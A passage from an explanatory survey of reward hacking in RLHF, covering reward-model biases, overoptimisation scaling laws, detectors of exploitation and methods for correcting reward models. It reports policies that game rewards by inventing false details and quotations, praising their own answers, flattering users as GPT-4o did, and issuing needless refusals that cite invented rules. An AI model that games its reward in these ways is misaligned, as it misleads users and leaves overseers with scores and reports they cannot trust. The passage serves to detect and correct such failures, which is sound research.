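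| Feature added to the answer | Change in score | Judge's win rate | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | +1.16 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| A quotation from an official, with no source | +1.21 | 0.13 | 1.6% |
| A claim to learn continuously from conversations | +0.79 | 0.12 | 10.2% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.82 | 0.21 | 6.0% |
| Mistakes that get wrongdoers caught | +1.19 | 0.34 | 5.5% |
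| "Hope this helps!" at the end (not confirmed) | +0.92 | 0.50 | 0.0% |

The last row failed only because the judge had no preference. A policy could still learn to end every answer with the phrase, which would be harmless but would raise its scores without improving the answers.

### Triple spaces and invented details

Nobody would have thought to test for triple spaces, and the search found them by accident. One of the original answers contained a typo, and the language model proposed typos as a feature. Typos lowered the score, and so did the next variation, repeated words. Extra spacing came next and raised the score, and the program narrowed it to three spaces between words.

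The effect appeared in answers about political figures, so Wang and colleagues tested it on the other topics too. Triple spacing raised the score by 2.37 when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 3.68 when they wanted a work email. It raised the score on 13 topics and lowered it on seven. The average over all 20 is 0.07, so a test that mixed the topics would have found almost nothing. Training wouldn't average the effect away, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. On a political question, with a lead of 1.2, a Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the badly spaced answer 77% of the time.

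Invented details are a more serious problem. One topic consisted of questions about plausible events that never happened, such as a secret change to a video game. A good response is to say that the event can't be confirmed. The search found that adding a short quotation from a named official or company raised the score. The researchers suspected a broader problem, so they handwrote a feature that called for specific but false details about the event. It raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 15.6% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that an evaluator without the facts can take detail as a sign of quality.

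A strong bias matters most when the policy already sometimes produces the feature it rewards, because GRPO can reinforce only what it samples. None of the original answers had triple spaces, so a policy might never produce them. Unsourced quotations appeared in 1.6% of answers on their topic. At that rate, about one in eight groups of eight answers would contain one. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, saying that a policy may never learn some of these biases, but it is hard to predict which.

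The search can also miss preferences. The researchers tested the proposal step by building known preferences into a reward model. The step succeeded most often when some of the sampled answers had the preferred feature and others didn't. If every answer or none has it, comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers can't reveal the preference, and only a lucky mutation can find it. Five rounds of mutation seemed to find more than a single large batch of proposals, but the researchers ran each version only once.

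### Explaining a single preference

A developer may also want to know why a reward model scored one answer above another. *RewardExplainer*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), trains a language model to read two answers that a reward model has scored and name features that might explain the difference in their scores.

To test each explanation, another model adds the described feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become good examples for training the explainer further, and those that fail become bad examples. After this training, the explainer can explain new pairs of answers without the tests.

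On FsfairX, one of the three reward models, 35.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, compared with 44.4% to 48.4% for the trained explainers, depending on the language model. The gains were smaller on the other two reward models, where the best results were 41.4% and 45.3%. Even after training, more than half of these plausible explanations failed when someone changed the answers to check them. Explanations are therefore a good source of candidates, but a developer should test each one before using it to change a reward model.

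An explanation that passes doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the reward model either. The model may have scored an answer higher because it gave the right date. Before calling anything a bias, He and colleagues had to separate out the features that have nothing to do with quality.

### When a rewrite changes too much

Any method that uses rewritten answers assumes that the rewrite changed only the intended feature. This assumption clearly failed for one of the 17 candidates, which was the use of long bullet points in answers to prompts about TikTok videos, where short, punchy lines would be better. The score rose by 6.37 with GPT-5-mini as the rewriter, but by only 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast. All three models had the same instruction, so most of the large effect must come from how GPT-5-mini carried it out. Using three rewriters caught the problem, and the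 candidate failed the final test.

Using several rewriters doesn't help if they all make the same unwanted change. One original answer to a conspiracy theorist was "I can't help with that." Adding the advice about a mental health professional lengthened the answer from five words to 18 and meant that it was no longer a bare refusal. The reward model may score the new answer higher because of the advice itself, or because the refusal is less abrupt. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length instead would help to show which explanation is right.

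Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check the rewrites, and it rated at least 95% of each model's rewrites 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary. But GPT-5-mini was also one of the three models that wrote them, and an AI judge can miss a small change that a reward model responds to.

### Errors that the checking judge shares

The automatic search reports a feature only if the judge rates it poorly. If the reward model and the judge both overrate a feature, R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is above 0.5, so the program discards it no matter how many rounds the search runs.

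The refusals that quoted invented rules fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1. If the search had used either as its judge and produced similar refusals, it would probably have recorded them as an improvement. Reading the final list by hand wouldn't catch them, because the list contains only what the judge rejected.

The opposite mistake, where the judge wrongly counts a feature as bad, is easier to deal with because the feature ends up on the list and a person can take it off. The advice to see a mental health professional might be an example. The judge preferred the answer without it about four times out of five, but some people would find the advice considerate, and others would find it insulting to someone who had only asked about Tupac.

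Attorneys and law students, rather than an AI judge, decided which answer was good in each of RewardHackBench's legal pairs. Human review costs more and covers far fewer cases. It also works only when the reviewers can recognize the error, and a missing part of a legal test is easier to recognize than a subtle bug in a program.

### Why a clean result isn't enough

A reward model that misjudges 0.3% of the answers it will score would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 pairs drawn at random from such answers. Passing them all would be far better than any result in this section. Yet if the misjudged answers scored higher than sound ones, best-of-n or training could still make them common.

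Real tests aren't random samples of this kind, because people and language models wrote their bad answers to be bad in a particular way. RewardHackBench has 100 pairs in which the bad answer replaces legal advice with disclaimers, and two of the eight reward models preferred the real advice in 98.6% of the pairs they scored. That result is weak evidence of how they would score the refusals that quoted invented rules, which a policy found only after hundreds of training steps. The tests in this section use a fixed set of answers, while a policy can keep trying new ones until one scores well.

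## Detecting exploitation while a model is trained

A policy's answers change during training, so developers have to keep checking them. The basic warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while a gold score falls. If both judges use the same scale, the gap between them at training step t is

G(t) = average over the answers at step t of (training score − gold score).

Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 6.0 at step 100 to 8.5 at step 500, while the gold judge's falls from 5.8 to 5.0. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 3.5, and the answers are now worse according to the gold judge.

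A growing gap is weaker evidence than a falling gold score. Every judge makes random errors, and selecting answers with high scores also selects errors in their favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the training score is the true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. The real share of any gain in score is then

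variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. The gap between score and true quality keeps growing as the score rises, but true quality never falls. A falling gold score therefore needs another explanation, such as a feature that the training judge overrates.

### How the gold score rises and falls

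Gao's team at OpenAI measured how answer quality changes throughout optimisation against a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimised a policy against each one.

To compare amounts of optimisation, they used KL divergence, the measure of distance from the starting policy that also appears in the KL penalty. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, but it changes which answers come out, and its divergence depends only on n:

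KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd).

The number α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The table shows an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
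| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these numbers, a developer would have to sample well over a thousand answers per prompt to pass the peak. The team chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula, R = d(α − β ln d), fitted better.

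Larger reward models allowed higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because it didn't raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence.

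A developer can't use these formulas to decide when to stop training without some gold scores, because α and β are fitted to those scores. A KL limit found with one method also doesn't carry over to another, since reinforcement learning reached similar gains at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n.

### What later work changed

The same rise and fall occurs in methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured this using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Developers using these methods have no reward-model score to plot against the gold score.

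Gao's team had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, though it can still exploit errors. The logarithm grows slowly, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

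Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, sampling up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score rose roughly with √ln M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

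*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied Gao's approach to judges that compare two stories side by side. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories received more votes on Reddit, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. Smaller judges, some of which answered immediately while others reasoned first, learned from its verdicts. Each then trained a policy by repeatedly choosing between two new stories the policy had written.

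The judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher gold ratings. These are Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately peaked at 961. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer the policy's best version to its last about 85% of the time.

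Liu and colleagues had found the opposite, perhaps because their successful judges imitated the gold judge's written reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs only for the right verdict. Liu's judges that were rewarded only for the right verdict also allowed hacking. Raychev's gold judge answered immediately and was trained by the same method, like the judges that did better, so those judges may share its errors. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive.

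A gold score measures quality only by one judge's standards, and some policies have learned to exploit that judge too. Each check also takes extra computation. Other detectors track changes in the answers themselves.

### Answers far from the ordinary ones

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the expanded form of InfoRM, a method that compresses a reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers used to compute each score. InfoRM then looks for answers whose compressed states are in unusual positions.

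The compression is part of the reward model's training. The model encodes each answer as a bell curve in several dimensions, draws a random point from the curve, and computes the score from that point. Training rewards it for predicting which answer people preferred and penalises it for encoding each answer too distinctively, which favours keeping only the details that help to predict preferences. This should remove accidental details, but not every bias. If people preferred longer answers in the training data, length helps to predict their choices, so the compressed representation can keep it.

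The detector needs a reference group, and Miao's team used answers from the policy before reinforcement learning. They computed the mean μ of these answers' representations and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. For a new answer with representation s, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

It measures distance in units of ordinary variation. Suppose two unrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer 2 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if the difference is in the first dimension, which is common, and 4 if it is in the second, which is very rare. The straight-line distance would be 2 in both cases.

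If the reference answers follow a bell curve, the squared distance has a known distribution, so a program can calculate how often an ordinary answer would be at least as far out as the one being tested. In the example, that probability is 61% for the first answer and 0.03% for the second, so a detector with a 1% cut-off flags only the second. The share of answers it flags, which the team calls the Mahalanobis outlier probability, should start near 1%, and a steady rise during training is a warning sign of possible reward hacking.

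The team tested the idea with four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they showed common patterns of reward hacking, such as excessive caution or repetition. The hacked answers lay much further from the reference group than the other answers from trained policies, which stayed close to it. The separation didn't appear in a standard reward model's representation, so the compression seems to matter.

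The distance can also serve as a penalty during training. The table compares policies trained with InfoRM and the penalty against policies trained with InfoRM alone. GPT-4 chose the winner, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | Helpful prompts: wins | Helpful prompts: losses | Harmless prompts: wins | Harmless prompts: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 16.3% |
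| Mistral 7B | 31.5% | 19.4% | 42.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 19.6% |

The penalty helped more on the harmlessness prompts. Compared with InfoRM plus a KL penalty, on the helpfulness prompts it won at least 50% of comparisons and lost at most 17%. The harmlessness results were much closer.

GPT-4 supplied both the labels for hacked answers and the verdicts in the table. The results therefore show that distance finds the kinds of hacking GPT-4 can recognise, and any hacking GPT-4 missed would count as a normal answer. Distance also doesn't measure whether an answer is better or worse. It could flag a policy that learned a useful new way of answering, so a developer still has to read the flagged answers.

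*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also uses the reward model's internal representations, but trains its detector, the auditor, on exploits. One policy searches for answers that the reward model overrates, and the auditor learns to recognise them. The auditor then reduces the reward for similar answers while the real policy trains. The auditor's coverage depends on which exploits the first policy finds.

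### Planted preferences and auditing agents

To measure whether a detector warns at the right time, researchers need to know when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made this possible in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known fault to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second checked for a planted feature, and the policy received an extra 0.5 whenever the feature was present.

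The planted features were particular words, polite closing phrases, a fixed three-part layout, and praise of the answer itself. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, with one feature per run. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs but not in the other two, perhaps because the feature was too rare in its answers.

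The gap G(t) is 0.5 times the share of answers with the planted feature. The team dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap passed a threshold and the feature was also common among the highest-scoring answers. They averaged both measures over five steps, tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. For the three-part layout, which spread gradually, the 12 results ranged from step 301 to step 443, so the start depends partly on how it is defined.

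Self-praise took longest to appear, at step 478 on VerInstruct and 460 on HealthBench. The policies learned to add a closing comment that judged their own answer or declared that it met every requirement. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise in a good answer were about half the odds in a bad one, so improving the answers tended to reduce it. Features that were about equally common in good and bad answers spread sooner. For example, the polite closings began to spread rapidly at step 68.

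The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 23.7 on a separate test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after the same training without the planted bonus and 31.7 before any training. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 and the policy without the bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the policy that was worse at following instructions.

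The team then gave several detectors the records of the six hacked runs, which contained the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The team's own detector is a language model agent that can sample answers from any step, count patterns and run programs. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. For comparison, the team tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and a simpler monitor that read three answers and their reasoning from each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

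| Planted feature and dataset | Start of hacking | Team's agent | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Three-part layout, VerInstruct | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 91 | 86 | 110 | No alert |
| Polite closings, HealthBench | 68 | 75 | 90 | No alert |
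| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 454 | 450 | No alert |

The team's agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, was off by 120 steps in total, an average of 20 per run. Claude Code was off by 274 steps with Opus and by 420 with the smaller Haiku model, mostly because Haiku reported hacking 302 steps too early in one run. Showing the simple monitor the training scores didn't help; it still missed the hacking in three runs.

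An alert at the right training step sometimes identified the wrong fault. A version of the team's agent built on a different Qwen model placed the start of the HealthBench self-praise to within one step but described it as a formatting template. Haiku's early alert in the same run attributed the problem to longer answers. A developer who tried to fix the formatting or the length would have left the self-praise in place.

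The early alerts are false alarms about timing, but the study gives no rate of false alarms on healthy training runs because every run in the test contained hacking. Including the two runs in which nothing went wrong would have been a useful, if small, check. The planted features also leave visible traces in the text, whereas an agent would have to check the facts to find a confidently stated false date.

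Wang and colleagues also treat the score without the bonus as clean, although it comes from an AI judge that has its own faults. When two of the researchers scored answers from 24 steps by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Labelling answers and comparing them with earlier ones

An answer can be acceptable by itself and still be worse than the one the policy would have given before training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, use both scoring formats to find such cases. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Most of the training rewards were programmed rules, so this isn't a test of learned judges, but the detection method would work with them too.

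A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the gold judge. It labelled each answer from the trained policy as hacking or not, and the reward hacking rate is the share labelled as hacking. For each prompt, the judge also gave a score from 0 to 10 to the trained policy's answer and to the answer from before reinforcement learning. The average difference between the two scores shows whether quality rose or fell, and the worse rate is the share of prompts on which the new answer scored lower.

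The table shows policies of two sizes trained with a reward that checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. It also shows a large policy whose reward looked for keywords from a reference answer as well.

| Policy and reward | Hacking rate, single answers | Average change from before training |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, form only | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| 32B, form only | 18.3% | −0.64 |
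| 32B, form and reference | 11.9% | +0.22 |

In the comparison, 54.9% of the larger policy's answers under the form-only reward were worse than before, and the judge hadn't labelled most of these as hacking. Even with the better reward, 26.4% of the answers got worse. Judged by single answers alone, the larger policy seems to have solved more than half the problem.

Yao and colleagues also wanted to separate faults that training caused from faults the model already had. They measured the hacking rate on only the prompts where the model's answer earned a higher training reward after training than before. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacked, including 30 of the 60 whose reward rose. The hacking rate is then 50% where the reward rose and 40% overall, which suggests that the reward favours hacked answers. They found this pattern in several settings and concluded that training was creating new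 failures.

The measure doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it uses the hacking label for the new answer only. If the model refused a harmless question before training, and then learned to word the refusal in a way that earned more reward, the case would count as a new failure. Labelling the old answer as well would show whether the failure was new.

### How well models recognise known examples

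Both of these studies depend on a language model's ability to recognise exploitation in what it reads. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into one benchmark and tests this ability on examples from six of them. Only two of the benchmark's six categories, style gaming and sycophancy, mainly concern faults that a learned judge might reward. The others cover behaviour such as passing tests without solving the task, tampering with the reward code and concealing what the model did.

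The style examples consist of padding and other surface features that raise a score. In one, a recommendation letter is scored partly on how many positive words it contains, so the model fills it with superlatives. Six language models judged examples like this without special training. Qwen 3.5 Flash was right on 95.3% of the style examples, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on 94.7% and GPT-5 Nano on only 66.2%. Sycophancy appears only in multiple-choice questions, which weren't part of this test.

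These figures probably overstate how well a detector would do during training. In the letter example, the scoring rule is known, so the detector can look for answers that exploit it. A learned reward model has no written rule to show the detector that it overrates confident answers or triple spaces.

Hacked answers may also be much rarer early in training. Gemini wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples across all categories. Suppose a detector with that false-positive rate also catches 90% of hacked answers, and one answer in a hundred is hacked. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 90 hacked ones and about 218 clean ones, so roughly seven in ten alerts would be false. A developer would learn more from a rising rate of alerts than from any single alert.

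### Two cases from ChatGPT

OpenAI has described two cases in which its models learned an unwanted habit from a reward and the usual checks didn't stop it. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubtful ideas and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In May 2025, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating usually applies to a single answer, and people sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

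The model had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. These results did little to rule out sycophancy, because no pre-release evaluation specifically measured it and users in a trial can favour a model for the same flattery that earns thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

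The second habit was much less harmful. From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In April 2026 the company traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could choose. Answers in that style were a small share of ChatGPT's output but contained most of the mentions of goblins.

OpenAI found the cause by comparing rewards for answers to the same problem with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with the words. The habit had also spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI's explanation is that a habit learned under one condition can carry over to others, especially when later training reuses the model's own answers.

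A single goblin in an answer is harmless and may even be charming, so a judge reading one answer at a time has little reason to object. The habit didn't cause a benchmark score to collapse either, and it became obvious only when people counted the word across many answers and model versions. Once OpenAI knew which word to look for, it could easily compare the rewards for answers with and without goblins, but those answers could also have differed in other ways. Counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ only in the goblin, would better test whether the reward model was responding to the goblin itself.

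## Correcting a reward model once an error is known

A developer who knows that a reward model overrates off-topic answers, or answers that contain a particular word, can try to correct it by adding training pairs that contradict the error, adding a term to the loss, or changing the weights in the finished model's reward head. The first two require more training. Editing the head takes little computation, but it can only reweight what the hidden state already contains.

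### Adding answers from other prompts

In an ordinary preference pair, both answers usually address the prompt, so the pair teaches the reward model little about answers that don't. *RRM* (robust reward model), by Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues (2025), adds examples of such answers by taking existing answers and pairing them with different prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one that wasn't, and if neither was, the pair is labelled a tie.

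Take the plain tip on removing stains and the polished essay on how wool carpets are made. Under three prompts, they give three training examples:

| Prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet? | Tip is better |
| How are wool carpets made? | Essay is better |
| When did the Suez Canal open? | Tie |

Suppose the reward model scores style alone and gives the essay a lead of d. The first example pushes d down and the second pushes it up by the same rule, so the best the model can do is set d to 0, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each example, the same as guessing. If the score instead adds 1 when an answer fits the prompt and subtracts 1 when it doesn't, the right answer leads by 2 both times and the loss falls to 0.13. Unlike ordinary pairs, which reward the model for learning style, these two reward it only for using the prompt. The tie trains the model not to count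 polish when neither answer addresses the question.

An answer drawn at random from another prompt is usually about something else, so the pair is easy to rank. A model could learn to reject an essay on carpets as an answer to a question about canals and still prefer the formula for a cube's surface area when the prompt asks for the number. Taking answers from similar prompts, as Contrast Instructions did, would give harder pairs. Swapping also doesn't teach the model which answers are correct, because "1869" and "1879" both fit the question about the Suez Canal and both are rejected when paired with any other question.

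### Adding a measure of fit to the loss

CARP, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, directly measures how well an answer fits the question. It is based on the idea that a reader should be able to guess the question from a relevant answer.

The team built a predictor that does this with lists of numbers instead of words. A language model, LLaMA-3-8B, turns the prompt into a hidden state, e(x). A second network turns the answer into a long list of features and keeps only the 192 strongest. The predictor learns to convert those features into a guess at the prompt's hidden state, p(y). Its squared error is the measure of fit:

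s(x, y) = ‖p(y) − e(x)‖².

A low error means the answer fits. The training data contained 20,000 prompts, each with four answers from different sources. The four answers share a subject but vary in style, so the predictor does best by relying on the subject.

To check this, the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 good answers to be longer or more flattering. The predictor assigned the original a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. The figure was 79.3% with one answer per prompt and 83.3% with one answer to each of 80,000 prompts, so several answers to the same prompt helped more than extra prompts did. The predictor was right only 48.7% of the time when comparing answers people preferred with answers they rejected.

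CARP then adds the error to the Bradley–Terry loss, with a weight k:

loss = −log sigmoid([r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)] + k[s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)]).

The plus sign looks wrong, since it seems to credit the preferred answer for fitting badly. But ordinary training would make r fit the preferences, and here r + ks has to fit them. If ordinary training would have produced the score r₀, the new reward model learns

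r(x, y) = r₀(x, y) − k·s(x, y).

Suppose r₀ gives the essay 2.0 and the tip 1.0 on the wine question, and k·s is 3.0 for the essay and 0.5 for the tip. Subtracting k·s gives the essay −1.0 and the tip 0.5, so the tip now scores higher.

The extra term also strengthens updates from pairs where the preference agrees with the measure of fit and weakens updates from pairs where it disagrees. Without the term, a pair with equal scores has an update strength of 0.5. With it, the strength rises to 0.88 if the preferred answer fits better and k times the difference in error is 2, and falls to 0.12 if the preferred answer fits worse by the same amount.

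The formula for the final score is exact only if training reaches the best possible solution. The team set k to 64,000 for its larger model, so a difference of 0.0001 in the error shifts the target by 6.4 points. Two passes through the data may not be enough for the reward model to learn such a steep penalty.

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is the right answer to some requests, but its error is high because nobody could guess the request from it. CARP therefore drops the extra term and uses the ordinary loss when the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005. This affected about 7% of the training pairs.

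The team trained reward models from Gemma-2-9B-it on 70,000 preference pairs to compare CARP, ordinary training and the team's own version of RRM. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37 | 97.21 | 94.69 |
| Hard chat | 63.37 | 67.98 | 68.86 |
| Safety | 89.73 | 80.95 | 88.24 |
| Reasoning | 82.88 | 91.40 | 89.87 |
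| All pairs | 83.22 | 85.93 | 86.83 |

On this evidence, CARP and RRM are about equally good. CARP's lead is less than a point, and with a 2-billion-parameter model RRM scored higher, 75.51% to 74.54%. The team also reports CARP's results at its best-performing k, and had to adapt RRM because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't handle ties.

Both lost accuracy on safety, RRM by nearly nine points, possibly because of swapped refusals. If two prompts ask for something dangerous, the refusal written for one suits the other just as well, but RRM labels it as the worse answer. CARP's threshold seems to avoid most of this damage.

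A more direct test compared long answers that stayed on topic with equally long ones that drifted. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic answer higher 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. CARP's model did so 64.2% of the time, so it still favoured the drifting answer in more than a third of cases. When two versions differed only in length, the ordinary model favoured one length about three times out of four, while CARP's model favoured each about equally often. Since the measure of fit doesn't distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, much of the gain on RewardBench probably comes from CARP's model being less influenced by style.

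The team tested CARP on best-of-n with eight answers, and the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%. They didn't train a policy on its scores. A policy trained that way might learn to repeat the question in its answer, because doing so makes the prompt very easy to predict. CARP can also reward false answers that are on topic, as the team acknowledges.

### Editing the reward head

Liu and colleagues, who built RewardHackBench, correct a finished reward model without any training. Their method, HARVE, changes the weights W in the reward head's formula, r = Wᵀh, where r is the score and h is the hidden state. If bad answers outscore good ones because h shifts in a particular direction, changing W can stop that shift from raising the score.

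HARVE works in four steps.

1. For each reward model, pick the three or four kinds of legal error that it handles worst.
2. For each kind, collect the training pairs that fooled the model. Subtract the good answer's hidden state from the bad one's, average the differences, and scale the result to length 1. Call it v.
3. Combine the directions for all the chosen errors. P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying along them.
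4. Replace the weights with W_new = W − αPW, where α sets the strength of the edit.

An invented example with a hidden state of two numbers shows the effect of α. The first number tracks sound reasoning, the second tracks polish, and the weights are W = (1, 2). A good answer with h = (3, 1) scores 5 and a bad one with h = (2, 2) scores 6, so the model ranks this pair in the wrong order.

The two answers differ by (−1, 1), which scaled to length 1 is v = (−0.71, 0.71). The part of W that lies along v is (−0.5, 0.5). With α = 1, the new weights are (1.5, 1.5), and both answers score 6. With α = 1.25, the weights are (1.625, 1.375), and the good answer scores higher, 6.25 to 6.

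The edit also affects pairs the model had ranked correctly. Suppose that for another prompt the better answer has h = (3, 3) and the worse one has h = (3.5, 2).

| Strength α | Weights | Good answer's lead, fooled pair | Better answer's lead, other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | −1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | (1.625, 1.375) | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2.5 | (2.25, 0.75) | 1.50 | −0.38 |

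An α of 1 removes v's effect on the score, and a higher α penalises v. Liu and colleagues chose α for each of the eight reward models using separate pairs, and the values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. HARVE therefore replaces the original preference with a mild opposite one, which can score answers wrongly when the feature is a merit.

The paper reports that, on the targeted errors, the rate at which the good answer won rose by an average of 21.1 points, although the figures it lists for the eight models average about 24. Fine-tuning on the same legal pairs, mixed with general ones, helped much less. The table shows six of the eight models. No off-topic pairs were used to build the edits.

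| Reward model | α | Targeted errors | Off-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 47.4% → 65.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 52.2% → 69.0% |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 53.5% → 62.4% |
| GRM 3B | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 88.9% → 90.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 66.8% → 63.7% |

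RM-Mistral gained 18.1 points on off-topic pairs, while the large InternLM2 model lost 3.1, or seven of the 226 pairs. The off-topic answers tend to be more polished than the right ones, so a model that stops overrating polish would improve on these pairs without learning anything about relevance. That would explain why GRM and the larger Skywork model, which already did well, hardly changed.

The paper's text says that scores on errors outside the targeted group rose for all eight models, but its table shows small falls for three. The team also didn't use the edited models to train a policy.

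### Removing a habit by name

HARVE builds its directions from pairs that fooled the model. Fein and colleagues start from a named habit instead. To find the direction for hedging, they take the average hidden state of answers that open with a hedge and subtract the average for the same answers without it. They then remove that direction from the hidden state of every answer before the head scores it. The arithmetic is the same as HARVE's, because

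Wᵀ(h − α(vᵀh)v) = (W − α(vᵀW)v)ᵀh.

Changing the hidden state on the left gives the same score as changing the weights on the right. The methods differ in how they find v and in the strength they use. Fein's team kept the strength at 1 for most tests.

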